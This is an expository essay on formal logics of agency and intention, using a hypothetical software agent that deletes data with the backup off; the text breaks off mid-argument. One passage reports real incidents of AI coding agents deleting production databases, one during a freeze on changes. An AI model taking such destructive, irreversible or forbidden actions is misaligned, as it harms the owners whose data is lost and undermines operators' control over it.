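# Intention and Performed Action in Formal Models of Agency, and What They Imply for Artificial Agents

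## The basic notions and one example

Formal models of agency are mathematical descriptions of agents and their choices. Philosophers and logicians use them to state exactly what sentences such as "she could have stopped it" or "he did it on purpose" mean, and computer scientists use them to specify and check software that acts on its own. A model can represent that an agent could do something, meant to do it, or did it, but many models represent only some of these. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018), a survey of the main logics of action, divides them into logics that express only potential action (what an agent could do), only actual action, or both. It treats intention as an extension to these logics.

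Being able to do something, intending to do it and doing it are separate facts. A person may be able to delete a file and never do so, may plan to delete it tomorrow and forget, or may delete it by accident. If the deleted file was the only copy, its owner will want to know whether the person could have avoided deleting it and whether they meant to destroy it. Knowing only that the file was deleted is not enough to settle either question, and a model that omits one of the three facts cannot support a judgment of blame that depends on it.

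### Agents, actions and outcomes

An agent, in the widest sense, is anything that brings about events through its choices, such as a person, an organisation, or perhaps a computer program. An event is something that happens, such as an arm going up or a computer starting. According to Herzig and his co-authors, it is generally accepted that an action is an event that an agent brings about. On this view, switching on a computer is bringing it about that the computer starts. An outcome is a state of affairs that results from the action together with the circumstances.

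Philosophers have long asked what makes an event an action. Wittgenstein asked what remains when one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. If someone tickles me in my sleep, my arm may go up although I have not raised it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the most widespread theory is that a movement is an action when mental states, such as desires or intentions, cause it in the right way. Most formal models start from a list of the choices open to each agent and do not explain what makes them choices. The same mathematics can therefore describe a person or a program, so a successful description of a program is no evidence that it acts in the full philosophical sense.

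Many of these models also rely on possible worlds. A possible world is a way things could be that settles every relevant question. Herzig and his co-authors distinguish two ways of representing an event with possible worlds: as the set of worlds in which it occurs, or as a relation that pairs each world before the event with the worlds that could follow it. The first approach suits sentences about results ("I bring it about that the computer is on"), while the second suits sentences that also mention the means ("by pushing the power button").

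### Intention, desire and prediction

*Intention* (Anscombe, 1957), which set the terms of the modern debate, begins by distinguishing the expression of an intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention with which someone acts. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) distinguishes intentions by when the action is to take place. A driver may intend to start her car later today, which is a future-directed intention, or to start it now, which is a present-directed one. Neither intention guarantees that she starts it. In later logical work, "present-directed intention" has come to mean the purpose behind a choice. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023), for instance, includes a formula for an agent's present-directed intention to realize some state of affairs.

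Anscombe and Bratman disagree about where a theory of intention should start. Anscombe treats intentional action as the basic case and applies what holds of it to intentions for the future. Bratman thinks a theory should start with intentions for the future, because people plan what they will do in advance and then fit their other activities around it. Formal definitions are similarly divided. Some treat intention as a commitment that persists over time, while others infer a purpose from a single choice.

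An intention is more than a desire. Bratman distinguishes the two by a demand for consistency. Someone can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today while knowing that there is no time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both. This is because plans coordinate a person's activities, and a plan can do this well only if all its parts could come true together, given what the person believes. Desires also leave open what a person will do in a way that intentions do not. A patient may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can provide them, yet stay at home until she forms the intention to go.

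The desire-belief model, which Bratman rejects, reduces intentions to combinations of desires and beliefs instead of treating them as a separate kind of mental state. This dispute matters for formal work because many models contain only probabilities, which represent an agent's beliefs, and utilities, which are numbers for how much it values each result. These may be enough to define intention if the reduction succeeds, but not if Bratman is right, because a ranking of results does not show that the agent has settled on anything. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes intention as a contested term in AI and consensus on its formal definition as an open problem.

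Prediction also differs from intention, although English often uses the same words for both. "I am going to be late" may be a prediction based on traffic or a statement of a plan to arrive late. Anscombe distinguishes the two by how a speaker could justify them. A prediction is justified by evidence that the thing will happen, and an intention by a reason for doing it. In her example, a man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopper's own list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. The words "deletion at midnight" in a computer log could likewise be a monitoring tool's forecast or an agent's plan.

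Anscombe also observed that one action has many descriptions, and that the agent may know of it under only some of them. Suppose a man works the handle of a pump. He is moving his arm, pumping water, refilling a house's supply and, because someone has contaminated the source, poisoning the people who live there. His action is intentional under a description if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it under that description. The question does not apply if he can truthfully reply that he did not know he was doing that. In Donald Davidson's version, someone flips a switch, turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. Davidson holds that this is one action, intentional under the first two descriptions only.

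Anscombe then changes the case so that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She argues that this reply does not give the kind of reason her question "Why?" asks for, and then asks whether a man can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) holds that such a man poisons the household intentionally even though he does not intend to. "Intended" and "intentional" may therefore apply to different sets of actions.

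Dependence on descriptions is hard to represent in a logic that identifies events with sets of worlds. All the logics of agency in the survey by Herzig and colleagues that describe an action by its result obey a principle of equivalents: if two sentences express the same proposition, whoever brings about one brings about the other. If Zorro is Don Diego, a sergeant who brings about the death of Zorro also brings about the death of Don Diego, whatever he believed about who Zorro was. This seems correct as a claim about what the sergeant did, but a model needs more structure to represent what he knew or intended.

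### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

"Responsible" also has more than one meaning. It can refer to a duty, as when a student is responsible for handing in an essay by Friday. Ramírez Abarca calls this forward-looking responsibility and contrasts it with backward-looking responsibility, which concerns something that has already happened, such as a killing being tried in court. Disputes about blame concern the backward-looking kind.

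The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal from moral responsibility. A person is causally responsible for an outcome they have caused. To be morally responsible, they must also stand in the right relation to the action to be properly held accountable for it. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on language models, describes one demanding version of that relation, in which the agent must be the author of its actions in a meaningful sense, able to endorse, revise and answer for them.

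Theorists who want a formal definition break the relation into parts. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) divides it into causality, a degree of blameworthiness, and intention. Ramírez Abarca divides it into agency, knowledge and belief, intentions, and what the agent ought to have done. Anscombe's descriptions show why Ramírez Abarca includes knowledge. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* gives the example of someone who throws a baseball and breaks a window. Before holding the thrower responsible for the window, we have to ask whether he knew, or should have known, that "breaking a window" was a true description of what he was doing.

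Legal responsibility is answerability under the rules of a legal system, so a moral judgement of an act does not settle it. Williams (2006), in *Responsibility*, contrasts the informal judgements of everyday morality with the formal judgements of law. Ramírez Abarca imagines a Texas judge trying a driver who hit and killed a traffic officer at a school crossing. The charge is first-degree murder and the penalty may be death, so the judge has to apply the prevailing definitions of criminal liability precisely. The law also has its own rules about who can be a party. As *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) points out, a newborn child is a legal person but lacks an adult's capacity to create or alter rights and duties by acting.

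### A deletion with the backup off

A small example combines these notions. A software agent, A, manages a disk that is running out of space. The disk holds the live copy of a set of data, which A can archive or delete, or A can wait. Archiving moves the data to other storage, and deleting erases the live copy. Both of these actions free the space, while waiting leaves everything in place. An operator, B, has the backup switched either on or off. Data loss occurs only if A deletes while the backup is off.

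Freeing the space adds 10 to A's utility. Archiving subtracts 2, while deleting and waiting subtract nothing. A's goals don't include preserving the data, so its utility is the same whether or not the data survive. The backup is off with probability 0.1. A cannot see the setting when it acts, but it estimates the same probability. The labels h₁ to h₆ stand for the six ways things can go.

| Label | A's action | Backup | Live copy | Disk space | Data | Value to A | Probability, given A's action |
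|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | archive | on | moved | free | safe | 8 | 0.9 |
| h₂ | archive | off | moved | free | safe | 8 | 0.1 |
| h₃ | delete | on | erased | free | safe | 10 | 0.9 |
| h₄ | delete | off | erased | free | lost | 10 | 0.1 |
| h₅ | wait | on | in place | full | safe | 0 | 0.9 |
| h₆ | wait | off | in place | full | safe | 0 | 0.1 |

In fact A deletes and the backup is off, which is h₄.

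B's setting doesn't change the value column, so the probability of 0.1 doesn't affect how A compares its options. It would if A's goals included keeping the data. Suppose losing the data reduced the value by L. Deleting would then be worth 10 − 0.1L on average, against 8 for archiving, so archiving would be better once L exceeded 20.

The table is close to a causal model in the style of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. They describe a situation with variables and with equations that fix the values of some variables from the values of others. One variable ranges over the agent's available actions. Here its values are archive, delete and wait, and a second variable gives the state of the backup. One of the equations makes "data lost" true exactly when the action is delete and the backup is off. A world, in their terminology, assigns a value to every variable that the equations determine, and each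 row of the table describes one world.

Similar cases have occurred. The OECD incident record *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes how a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 erased a rental management platform's production database and all its backups. The record's summary is machine-generated, but TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* gives a similar account and adds that a single call removed both because the backups were on the same volume as the live data. The company's founder considered that arrangement more important than the model's decision. Fortune (2025) reported a user's account of a Replit agent that deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes.

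### Moments, histories and what is possible

Logicians often draw such a situation as a tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) defines a moment as an instantaneous state of the whole system, and a history as a complete course of events, represented by a path through the tree that no further moment could extend. Histories branch only toward the future, so every moment has exactly one past but may have many futures.

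Let m be the moment at which A acts and B fixes the backup setting, neither seeing what the other does. Six histories then pass through m, one for each row of the table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009), an agent in such a tree usually cannot select the one future that will become actual, but can rule some futures out. A rules out h₁, h₂, h₅ and h₆ by deleting. Whether h₃ or h₄ comes about depends on B.

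Because the future is open at m, a sentence such as "the data will be lost" has no truth value at m alone. It is true at m relative to h₄ and false relative to the other five histories. So logicians evaluate sentences at a moment paired with a history that passes through it.

A modal operator is a symbol that, placed in front of a sentence, forms a new sentence whose truth depends on the truth of the old one at other points of the model. The operator ◇ stands for historical possibility. For any sentence φ, ◇φ is true at m and a history h if φ is true at m and at least one history through m, which need not be h. The operator □ stands for historical necessity and requires φ to be true at m on every history through m. If φ is "the data will be lost", ◇φ is true at m even relative to h₅, on which A waits and nothing happens to the data, while □φ is false at m relative to every history. Other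 operators work in the same way with a different range of points. For the stit operator [A], short for "A sees to it that", the range is the histories that A's present choice leaves open. For knowledge operators, it is the points that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one.

Historical possibility changes with time. At m it is possible that A archives the data. A moment later, on h₄, this is no longer possible, although one can still imagine that A had archived the data. Historical possibility also does not depend on what anyone knows. If B had switched the backup off an hour before A acted, only three histories would pass through m, one for each of A's options, and deleting without losing the data would no longer be historically possible. As far as A knew, it would still be possible, and the probability of 0.1 would measure only A's ignorance of a setting already in place.

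## Possible actions and performed actions

The six histories through m show everything that could happen when A acts, but the tree does not mark h₄ as the one that does happen. Many formalisms for reasoning about agents likewise describe the options open at a moment but cannot record which one the agent took. Others describe only the events that occur and leave out the options the agent did not take.

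Herzig and colleagues classify logics of action both by whether they describe potential or actual action and by whether their formulas mention only an action's result or also the means.

| | Result only | Means and result |
|---|---|---|
| Potential action only | coalition logic, alternating-time temporal logic | propositional dynamic logic |
| Actual action only | logic of bringing-it-about | linear dynamic logic |
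| Both | stit logic, Elgesem's version of bringing-it-about | dynamic logic with actual actions, Dynamic Logic of Agency |

They use "ability" as an umbrella term for everything potential, so two logics in the same row may mean quite different things by "can".

### Dynamic logic

Computer scientists invented dynamic logic to prove that programs are correct. Its forerunner, Hoare logic, uses statements of the form {P} S {Q}, meaning that if P holds before program S runs, Q holds when S finishes. Such a statement is useful even if nobody runs the program, because the programmer wants to know that Q would hold at the end of every run. Vaughan Pratt expressed these statements in a modal logic in the 1970s. In *Getting Started*, a history of the logic of action, Segerberg (1992) proposes thinking of an agent's option as something like a computer program.

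In this logic an action α is a set of transitions between possible worlds. There is an α-transition from w to v if the agent can execute α in w and v is a possible outcome. Several α-transitions may leave the same world, since the outcome may depend on chance or on other agents. The logic has two main operators:

- Poss(α, φ) is true at w if φ is true at the end of at least one α-transition from w.
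- After(α, φ) is true at w if φ is true at the end of every α-transition from w.

Poss and After can each be defined from the other, since After(α, φ) is equivalent to ¬Poss(α, ¬φ). Textbooks usually write Poss(α, φ) as ⟨α⟩φ and After(α, φ) as [α]φ. Complex actions can be built from simple ones using sequences, choices, repetitions and tests. For example, "chop until the tree is down" is a single action whose transitions lead from states where the tree is standing to states where it is down.

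In the deletion example, let w be the state of the system at m. Two transitions labelled "A:delete" leave w. One leads to a world where the data is safe and the other to a world where it is lost. Archiving and waiting also have two transitions each, but all four end with the data safe. The following are therefore true at w:

- Poss(A:delete, lost)
- After(A:delete, free)
- After(A:archive, safe)

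These formulas are true whatever A goes on to do. Suppose two copies of A manage identical disks, and one deletes while the other waits. The worlds and transitions are the same in both cases, so the same formulas are true at w. The label on a transition identifies the action that would take the system from one world to another, but does not record that anyone performed it. "Lost" is true at the world where the data is lost, but Poss and After only describe what can happen next, so no formula states which action led to that world.

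After(A:restore, safe) is true even if A has no command for restoring data, because no transition labelled "A:restore" then leaves w and so there is no counterexample. To claim that restoring would work, one must add Poss(A:restore, ⊤), where ⊤ is a sentence that is always true. Segerberg's definition of ability in a strong sense includes this condition. The agent must have a program that it can start, that always terminates, and that ends only in worlds where φ is true. Ability in his weak sense requires only a program with at least one run that ends in a world where φ is true, and A is able to lose the data only in this sense.

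### What agents can force

In coalition logic, which Marc Pauly developed to reason about games, a group can bring about φ if its members have a joint choice that ensures φ at the next step, whatever everyone else does. Alternating-time temporal logic extends this to strategies, which are series of choices over time. Neither logic has names for the actions involved.

A alone can ensure that the space is free, by archiving or deleting, and that the data is safe, by archiving or waiting. B alone can also ensure that the data is safe, by leaving the backup on. Neither alone can ensure that the data is lost, but together they can. These facts are useful to a designer, but they don't show what A and B did, which is what the owner wants to know after the loss. They would be equally true if A had archived. In *Independent agents in branching time*, Troquard (2007) draws the same contrast, saying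 that philosophical logics of agency deal with actual agency, while coalition logic deals with potential agency.

Naming actions in a formula still does not show which actions were performed. In *First-Order Coalition Logic*, Catta, Galimullin and Murano (2025) present a version of coalition logic in which formulas can specify an action for each agent. Such a formula is true if the combined actions lead to a state with the stated property. A formula stating that the loss follows if A deletes and B switches the backup off would therefore be true even if A actually waited.

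### Linear dynamic logic

According to Herzig and his co-authors, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque were probably the first to adapt dynamic logic to actual agency. In their models, exactly one history runs through each world. The operator Happ describes what occurs on that history. Happ(α, φ) means that the agent performs α and φ is true afterwards.

The characteristic axiom for basic actions, with i and j standing for agents, is:

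(Happ(i:α, ⊤) ∧ Happ(j:β, φ)) → Happ(i:α, φ)

If i performs α, j performs β, and φ is true after j's action, then φ is also true after i's action. On h₄, for instance, A deletes and B switches the backup off. The data is lost after B's action, so it is also lost after A's. The axiom allows two agents to act at once but requires their actions to lead to the same next world.

The corresponding principle for Poss fails. At w it is possible for A to archive and possible for A to delete with the data lost afterwards, but not possible for A to archive with the data lost afterwards. Possible actions may lead to different worlds, unlike performed actions, which all lead to the same one.

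Linear dynamic logic can therefore express what the two copies of A do differently. On h₄, Happ(A:delete, lost) is true and Happ(A:archive, ⊤) is false. Happ(A:restore, ⊤) is also false, because A has no such command. The logic does not distinguish an option that A declined from an action that A could never have performed, so it cannot describe an omission in the sense of Georg Henrik von Wright, a founder of the logic of action. According to Segerberg, von Wright held that an agent omits to produce a state of affairs only if it has an opportunity to produce it on that occasion. On this view, A omitted to archive the data, but its failure to restore the data was not an omission because A had no command to do so.

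Happ can also be true of an action that did not cause the state that follows it. On h₄, Happ(B:switch-off, free) is true because the space is free after B switches the backup off, although B did nothing to free it. Segerberg runs into the same difficulty when he tries to give von Wright's theory a formal semantics. An agent produces a state only if the agent's action brings it about, and Segerberg finds that a model containing only starting points, choices and end points does not capture this.

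### "Do implies can"

Emiliano Lorini and Robert Demolombe combined Poss and Happ in one language, which Herzig and his co-authors call dynamic logic with actual actions. In it, the deletion can be described together with an alternative:

Happ(A:delete, lost) ∧ Poss(A:archive, safe)

The two operators are connected by the principle "do implies can":

Happ(i:α, φ) → Poss(i:α, φ)

If an agent performs α and φ is true afterwards, then it was possible for the agent to perform α with φ true afterwards. This principle lets us infer what happens from what is possible. Suppose After(A:delete, free) is true and A deletes. If the space were still full afterwards, Happ(A:delete, ¬free) would be true, so Poss(A:delete, ¬free) would also be true by the principle. But this contradicts After(A:delete, free), so the space must be free.

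The Dynamic Logic of Agency reaches a similar result with fewer operators. It combines Happ with historical possibility and expresses potential action as ◇Happ(α, φ). "Do implies can" then needs no separate axiom, because the actual history is one of those that pass through the moment, and anything true on it is therefore historically possible. Stit logic also expresses both potential and performed action, but it describes choices by what they guarantee instead of naming them.

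These combined languages can express that A deleted the data and could have archived it, but not that A knew the backup was off or meant to destroy anything.

"Do implies can" is also much weaker than the claim that an agent could have done otherwise. If A deleted the data, the principle implies only that A could delete it, which would be true even if deleting were A's only option. Showing that A could have avoided the loss requires a separate premise about another action, such as ◇Happ(A:archive, safe).

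### Bringing it about

The logic of bringing-it-about takes a different approach, with no transitions and no explicit time. Its basic formula states that an agent brings it about that φ. Dag Elgesem added a formula for ability and defined both through a single function f. Given a world w and a set of worlds X, f(w, X) is the set of worlds where the agent realises the ability it has in w to bring about X. If X is the set of worlds where φ is true, then:

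- the agent can bring about φ at w if f(w, X) is not empty;
- the agent brings about φ at w if w itself belongs to f(w, X).

"Do implies can" follows at once, because a set that contains w is not empty.

Elgesem places three conditions on f. Every world in f(w, X) must belong to X, so whatever an agent brings about is true. Any world in both f(w, X) and f(w, Y) must be in f(w, X ∩ Y), so an agent who brings about two things also brings about their conjunction. And if X contains every world, f(w, X) is empty, so nobody can bring about what is true in every world. Governatori and Rotolo (2005), in *On the Axiomatisation of Elgesem's Logic of Agency and Ability*, illustrate the last condition with an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. The President of the United States has the power to bring it about that Moscow is destroyed, but not that Moscow either is or is not destroyed.

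Governatori and Rotolo also found that Elgesem's axioms do not suffice to prove that no agent can bring about a contradiction, although this is true in his models. It is true because f(w, X) is always part of X, and so is empty when X is empty. They show that adding the principle as an axiom repairs the system.

We can describe the deletion by treating the six histories as worlds and starting from h₄. Let f give h₁ to h₄, where A archives or deletes, for "the space is free", and h₁, h₂, h₅ and h₆, where A archives or waits, for "the data is safe". At h₄, A therefore brings it about that the space is free, and it can keep the data safe but does not. For the loss, the conditions on f allow the modeller to choose either {h₄} or the empty set. With {h₄}, A brings about the loss and so is able to bring it about, while with the empty set it neither brings it about nor is able to. There is no model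 in which A brings about the loss without being able to.

Without Elgesem's addition, the logic can express that A freed the space but not that A could have kept the data safe. Neither version can express that A freed the space by deletion.

### The lion, the dart player and the lucky hit

A lion in a zoo can catch a zebra, although there are no zebras in its cage. Elgesem uses this example to show that an ability can exist without being exercised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* makes the same point about a person who is able to raise her arm but is not raising it. The lion's case is more difficult because the lion has no opportunity to hunt, whereas the person could raise her arm now. At the lion's present moment there is no transition labelled "catch a zebra" and no history on which it catches one, so Poss and ◇Happ are both false. Elgesem's function f can still represent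 the ability, since it may select worlds outside the zoo.

Governatori and Rotolo accordingly treat what an agent can effectively do as a combination of ability and opportunity. If the archive storage were offline at m, A would be in the lion's position. It would still have the ability to archive data, but nobody could reasonably complain that it failed to do so at m. Such a complaint concerns what the agent could do on that occasion, so the relevant "can" is the narrower one of transitions and histories.

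Herzig and his co-authors describe another sense of ability, due to Kenny, in which I am able to do something if I usually succeed when I try to do it under normal conditions. An expert dart player is able to hit the bullseye in this sense and a layman is not, even though the layman's dart might land there. Kenny argued that modal logic cannot capture this notion, and Segerberg sets out two of his counterexamples.

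One of Kenny's examples is a pack of cards. I am able to pick a card, and every card is red or black, but I may have neither the ability to pick a red card nor the ability to pick a black one. Yet the usual laws for a possibility operator let us infer "possibly φ or possibly ψ" from "possibly φ or ψ". Poss obeys this law, so it does not express ability in Kenny's sense.

Ability in the sense of coalition logic does better here. By deleting, A can guarantee that the live copy is erased, and therefore that it is erased with the data either safe or lost, but A cannot guarantee either of these outcomes alone. The stit formula for ability, ◇[A]φ, requires a choice that guarantees φ, and a choice can guarantee that one of two things happens without settling which. This case therefore suggests that Herzig and his co-authors are mistaken in holding that the formula obeys the law about "or" and so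 fails Kenny's test.

In Kenny's other counterexample, a hopeless dart player hits the bullseye once but could not repeat it. Many modal logics allow the inference from "φ is true" to "φ is possible", but this player's success does not show that he has the ability to hit the bullseye. The case also casts doubt on "do implies can". That principle implies that the player could hit the bullseye, since he did, and Kenny would probably deny this.

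Whether this refutes the principle depends on what "do" and "can" mean. If they are read as Happ and Poss, there is no conflict, because Poss(throw, hit) means only that a hit was one of the possible results of the throw. If doing something requires guaranteeing it, the hit is not something the player did, since no throw of his guarantees a hit. Segerberg suggests that Kenny might accept a reply of this sort and refuse to describe the lucky hit as something the player does.

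Elgesem instead accepts abilities that someone exercises only once. Troquard (2014), in *Reasoning about coalitional agency and ability in the logics of "bringing-it-about"*, reports Elgesem's example of Bob Beamon, who jumped 8.90 metres at the 1968 Olympics. Beamon probably did not intend to jump exactly that far, but he brought it about, and Elgesem concludes that he was able to do it that day. The example gives less support for saying that a hopeless dart player who hits the bullseye was able to hit it. Beamon was exercising control towards a goal, which is what Elgesem thinks agency consists in, whereas the dart player has little control over where the dart lands. Troquard also cites Alfred Mele's distinction between a simple ability, which a single performance proves, and the ability to do something intentionally, which requires more. On that distinction, the player's hit shows that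 he had the simple ability to hit the bullseye, but not that he was able to do so intentionally.

"Do implies can" therefore holds if "can" means that the action was possible on that occasion, but not if it means Kenny's general ability, which, as Troquard notes, requires the agent to be able to repeat the performance.

### Why Kenny's ability is hard to formalise

Herzig and his co-authors say that no logic has yet captured Kenny's notion of ability satisfactorily. One difficulty they point to is that this ability is only loosely connected with performance. An agent can have the ability without acting, and acting is not evidence of the ability. A formal definition therefore can't rest solely on what happens in one world.

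Kenny's definition also contains several terms that the logics above lack. "Try" requires an account of attempts, "under normal conditions" requires a way to rank circumstances by how normal they are, and "usually" falls between the "some" of Poss and the "every" of After. In the deletion example, it is possible for A to erase the live copy without losing the data, but A cannot guarantee this because the backup may be off. Since the backup is on with probability 0.9, A would usually succeed, so by Kenny's standard it might well have the ability. If so, on h₄ A had the ability but tried and failed.

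Some philosophers analyse abilities through conditionals, such as "she would succeed if she tried". In *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, Kearl and Wallace (2024) argue that even the best recent accounts of this kind face counterexamples and take for granted the ability to perform basic actions. The second objection also applies to dynamic logic as an explanation of ability, since the modeller starts with a list of basic actions that each agent can perform. It doesn't affect the use of dynamic logic to work out what follows from that list.

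The models in *Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (2021) instead record occasions that confirm or disconfirm that an agent can bring something about, and use inductive reasoning to infer what the agent is "deemed" able to do. The modeller decides what counts as a confirmation, and a lucky hit could then be one entry in a record full of misses. This is closer to how people judge dart players, but an ability inferred from a record can be revised, unlike one defined by transitions or histories.

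## Seeing to it that something is so

Stit logic defines both doing something and being able to do it in terms of what an agent's choice guarantees. Its basic sentence is "A sees to it that φ". *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap 1991) traces the approach to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making it so that something is, or is not, the case. Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced the modern form in 1988. They also proposed that a sentence describes an agent as acting if we can rephrase it with "sees to it that". "A erased the live copy" passes this test because it amounts to "A saw to it that A erased the live copy", while "A ran out of disk space" fails because it can't be rephrased this way.

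Belnap had a grammatical reason for attaching an operator to sentences. Many philosophers follow Davidson in treating actions as events, but events, unlike sentences, cannot be negated. We need negation to describe refraining or to ask whether someone could have done otherwise.

### Choices in a tree

A stit model adds agents' choices to a tree of moments and histories. For each agent, the model partitions the histories that pass through a moment into groups, so that each history belongs to exactly one group. Each group is a possible choice for the agent at that moment, and by choosing, the agent confines the future to one group.

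At m, A has three choices (the rows below) and B has two (the columns).

| | B has the backup on | B has the backup off |
|---|---|---|
| A archives | h₁ | h₂ |
| A deletes | h₃ | h₄ |
| A waits | h₅ | h₆ |

A partition may have only one member, in which case the agent has no real choice at that moment. Belnap thinks most of us may be in this situation most of the time, and we certainly are when asleep. Before drawing the table, the modeller has to decide whether a program's partition ever has more than one member.

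One of Belnap's two conditions on choices is that no agent can choose between histories that have not yet divided. Suppose h₃ splits into two a week after m, depending on whether an auditor notices the deletion. Both continuations then belong to the same choice of A's at m, since A cannot settle at m what the auditor will do later.

The other condition is independence of agents, which Belnap calls "Something Happens". Whatever the agents choose at a moment, their choices must have at least one history in common, so no cell of the table may be empty. *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic* (Broersen and Meyer, 2014) calls this the central axiom of stit theory and interprets it as freedom of choice, meaning that one agent's choice cannot impair another's capacity to choose at the same moment.

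Independence is stronger than the name "Something Happens" suggests. If one cell were empty, something would still happen, because every remaining history would contain a choice by each agent. Herzig and colleagues describe two people who both want to go through a door. Each can get through if the other does nothing, but the door is too narrow for both at once. Independence therefore seems more plausible for choosing or trying than for acting.

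The same problem would arise if the disk had an interlock that blocked deletion while the backup was off, because the cell for h₄ would be empty. A modeller could restore independence by describing A's choice as issuing the delete command, which would have no effect while the backup was off. But [A]φ would then describe what follows from issuing the command rather than from deleting.

### Three operators

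The simplest operator is the Chellas stit, written [A]φ. It is true at a moment m and a history h if φ is true at m on every history in A's choice on h. On h₄, A deletes, which leaves h₃ and h₄ open. The space will be free on both, so [A](the space will be free) is true on h₄. [A](the data will be lost) is false on h₄, even though the data will be lost on that history, because it will not be lost on h₃.

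Brian Chellas's 1969 dissertation contains what Belnap thinks is the first explicit semantics for such an operator. In it, an agent sees to whatever is true in all the worlds under its control. Belnap complains that neither Chellas nor his successors made clear what relation between worlds this control was. The tree and the partition make it clear, because the worlds under an agent's control are the histories that its choice leaves open.

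The Chellas stit has the odd consequence that A sees to everything that is settled at m. Anything true on every history through m is also true on every history in A's choice, so □φ implies [A]φ. A therefore sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4. Likewise, a medic who sees to it that an injured man is bandaged also sees to it that there is an injured man, a conclusion Belnap rejects.

The deliberative stit removes this consequence. Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, require that φ be true on every history in the agent's choice and false on at least one other history through the moment. Franz von Kutschera had proposed the same operator in 1986. In symbols, with a superscript d to mark it:

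[A]ᵈφ = [A]φ ∧ ¬□φ

Despite its name, the operator requires only that the outcome was not already settled, not that the agent deliberate. The medic sees to the bandaging but not to the injury, which was settled before she arrived.

Belnap and Perloff's original operator, the achievement stit, looks back from a result to the choice that secured it. It relies on instants, or clock times, that one can compare across histories. An agent has seen to it that φ at the present moment if there is an earlier choice point that satisfies two conditions:

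- φ is true at the present instant on every history in the choice the agent made then.
- On some history through that choice point, φ is not settled true at the present instant.

Just after the deletion on h₄, the space is free. At the same clock time, it is also free on h₃, the other history in A's choice, but full on h₅, where A waited. A has therefore seen to it that the space is free, with m as the choice point. A has not seen to it that the data is lost, because the data is safe on h₃.

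Herzig and colleagues state the second condition without requiring the contrasting history to pass through the choice point. A choice could therefore seem to have made a difference because of a course of events that had become impossible long before the choice.

The achievement stit suits reports in the past tense, such as "A has freed the space", but a single earlier choice does not always secure a result. Belnap gives the example of someone who runs a mile in ten minutes but could have dropped out at any point. No single choice guaranteed that she would finish in that time, so Belnap extends the definition to cover results secured by a chain of choices.

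### Doing and being able to do

In stit logic, [A]φ means that A sees to it that φ, and ◇[A]φ means that A could do so. "Do implies can" holds for the same reason as in the Dynamic Logic of Agency.

◇[A]φ is much stronger than ◇φ. At m it is possible that the data will be lost, but it is not possible that A sees to it that the data will be lost, because none of A's three choices guarantees a loss. *Doing Without Action Types* (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2021) points out that this definition avoids Kenny's objection about the poor dart player, since no throw of his guarantees a hit.

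### Refraining

Not seeing to something is different from refraining from it. You did not see to it that the moon hung high last night, to use Belnap's example, but you did not refrain from it either. To refrain is to see to it that one does not see to something:

A refrains from seeing to φ = [A]ᵈ¬[A]ᵈφ

On this definition, refraining is something an agent does. Müller, in *On the Formal Structure of Continuous Action*, notes that for the deliberative stit, refraining from φ is equivalent to ◇[A]ᵈφ ∧ ¬[A]ᵈφ, which means that A could see to φ but does not. With the Chellas stit, ¬[A]φ always implies [A]¬[A]φ, so an agent refrains from everything it does not see to, including things it could not do, such as hanging the moon.

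On h₄, A refrains from seeing to it that the data is safe. A could have guaranteed this by archiving, but it deleted instead. The same is true on h₃, where the backup happens to save the data. A does not, on either history, see to it that the data is lost. The data's owner can therefore complain that A declined to protect it, but not that A alone guaranteed its loss.

Refraining from refraining is the same as doing. If A refrains from refraining from φ, then refraining is open to A but A does not refrain. Because refraining is open to A, A has some choice that guarantees φ. If A were not making such a choice, A would be able to see to φ but would not be doing so, which is what refraining is. Since A does not refrain, A sees to φ.

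The reverse also holds. If A deliberatively sees to φ, then φ is not settled, so A has another choice that leaves open a history on which φ is false. A would have refrained by making that choice, so A could have refrained but did not.

For the achievement stit, the equivalence holds only if no agent makes infinitely many real choices within a finite time. Belnap calls an agent who does so a Busy Chooser, and his ten-minute miler is an example. He says any counterexample must involve a Busy Chooser, and he dismisses supposed counterexamples in which people just lock themselves in a room or get drunk to avoid refraining.

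These definitions also separate two meanings of "could have done otherwise". On h₃ B leaves the backup on and so sees to it that the data is safe. B could have refrained by turning the backup off, but could not have seen to it that the data was lost, because A might have archived or waited. An agent who deliberatively sees to something could always have refrained, but may not have been able to guarantee the opposite. With the achievement stit, the agent may not even have been able to refrain, because the other choice does not rule out a later chance to see to φ, which the agent might take.

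### Who saw to the loss

Stit logic extends to groups by combining their members' choices. [A,B]φ is true if φ is true on every history that belongs both to A's choice and to B's. On h₄, the operators give these results:

| Agent | Histories left open | The space will be free | The data will be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | h₃, h₄ | guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| B | h₂, h₄, h₆ | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
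| A and B together | h₄ | guaranteed | guaranteed |

Neither A nor B alone sees to it that the data is lost, but together they do. The loss was not settled at m, so together they also see to it in the deliberative sense.

Independence explains why neither could have done it alone. If A can guarantee one thing and B another, there must be a history on which both do so:

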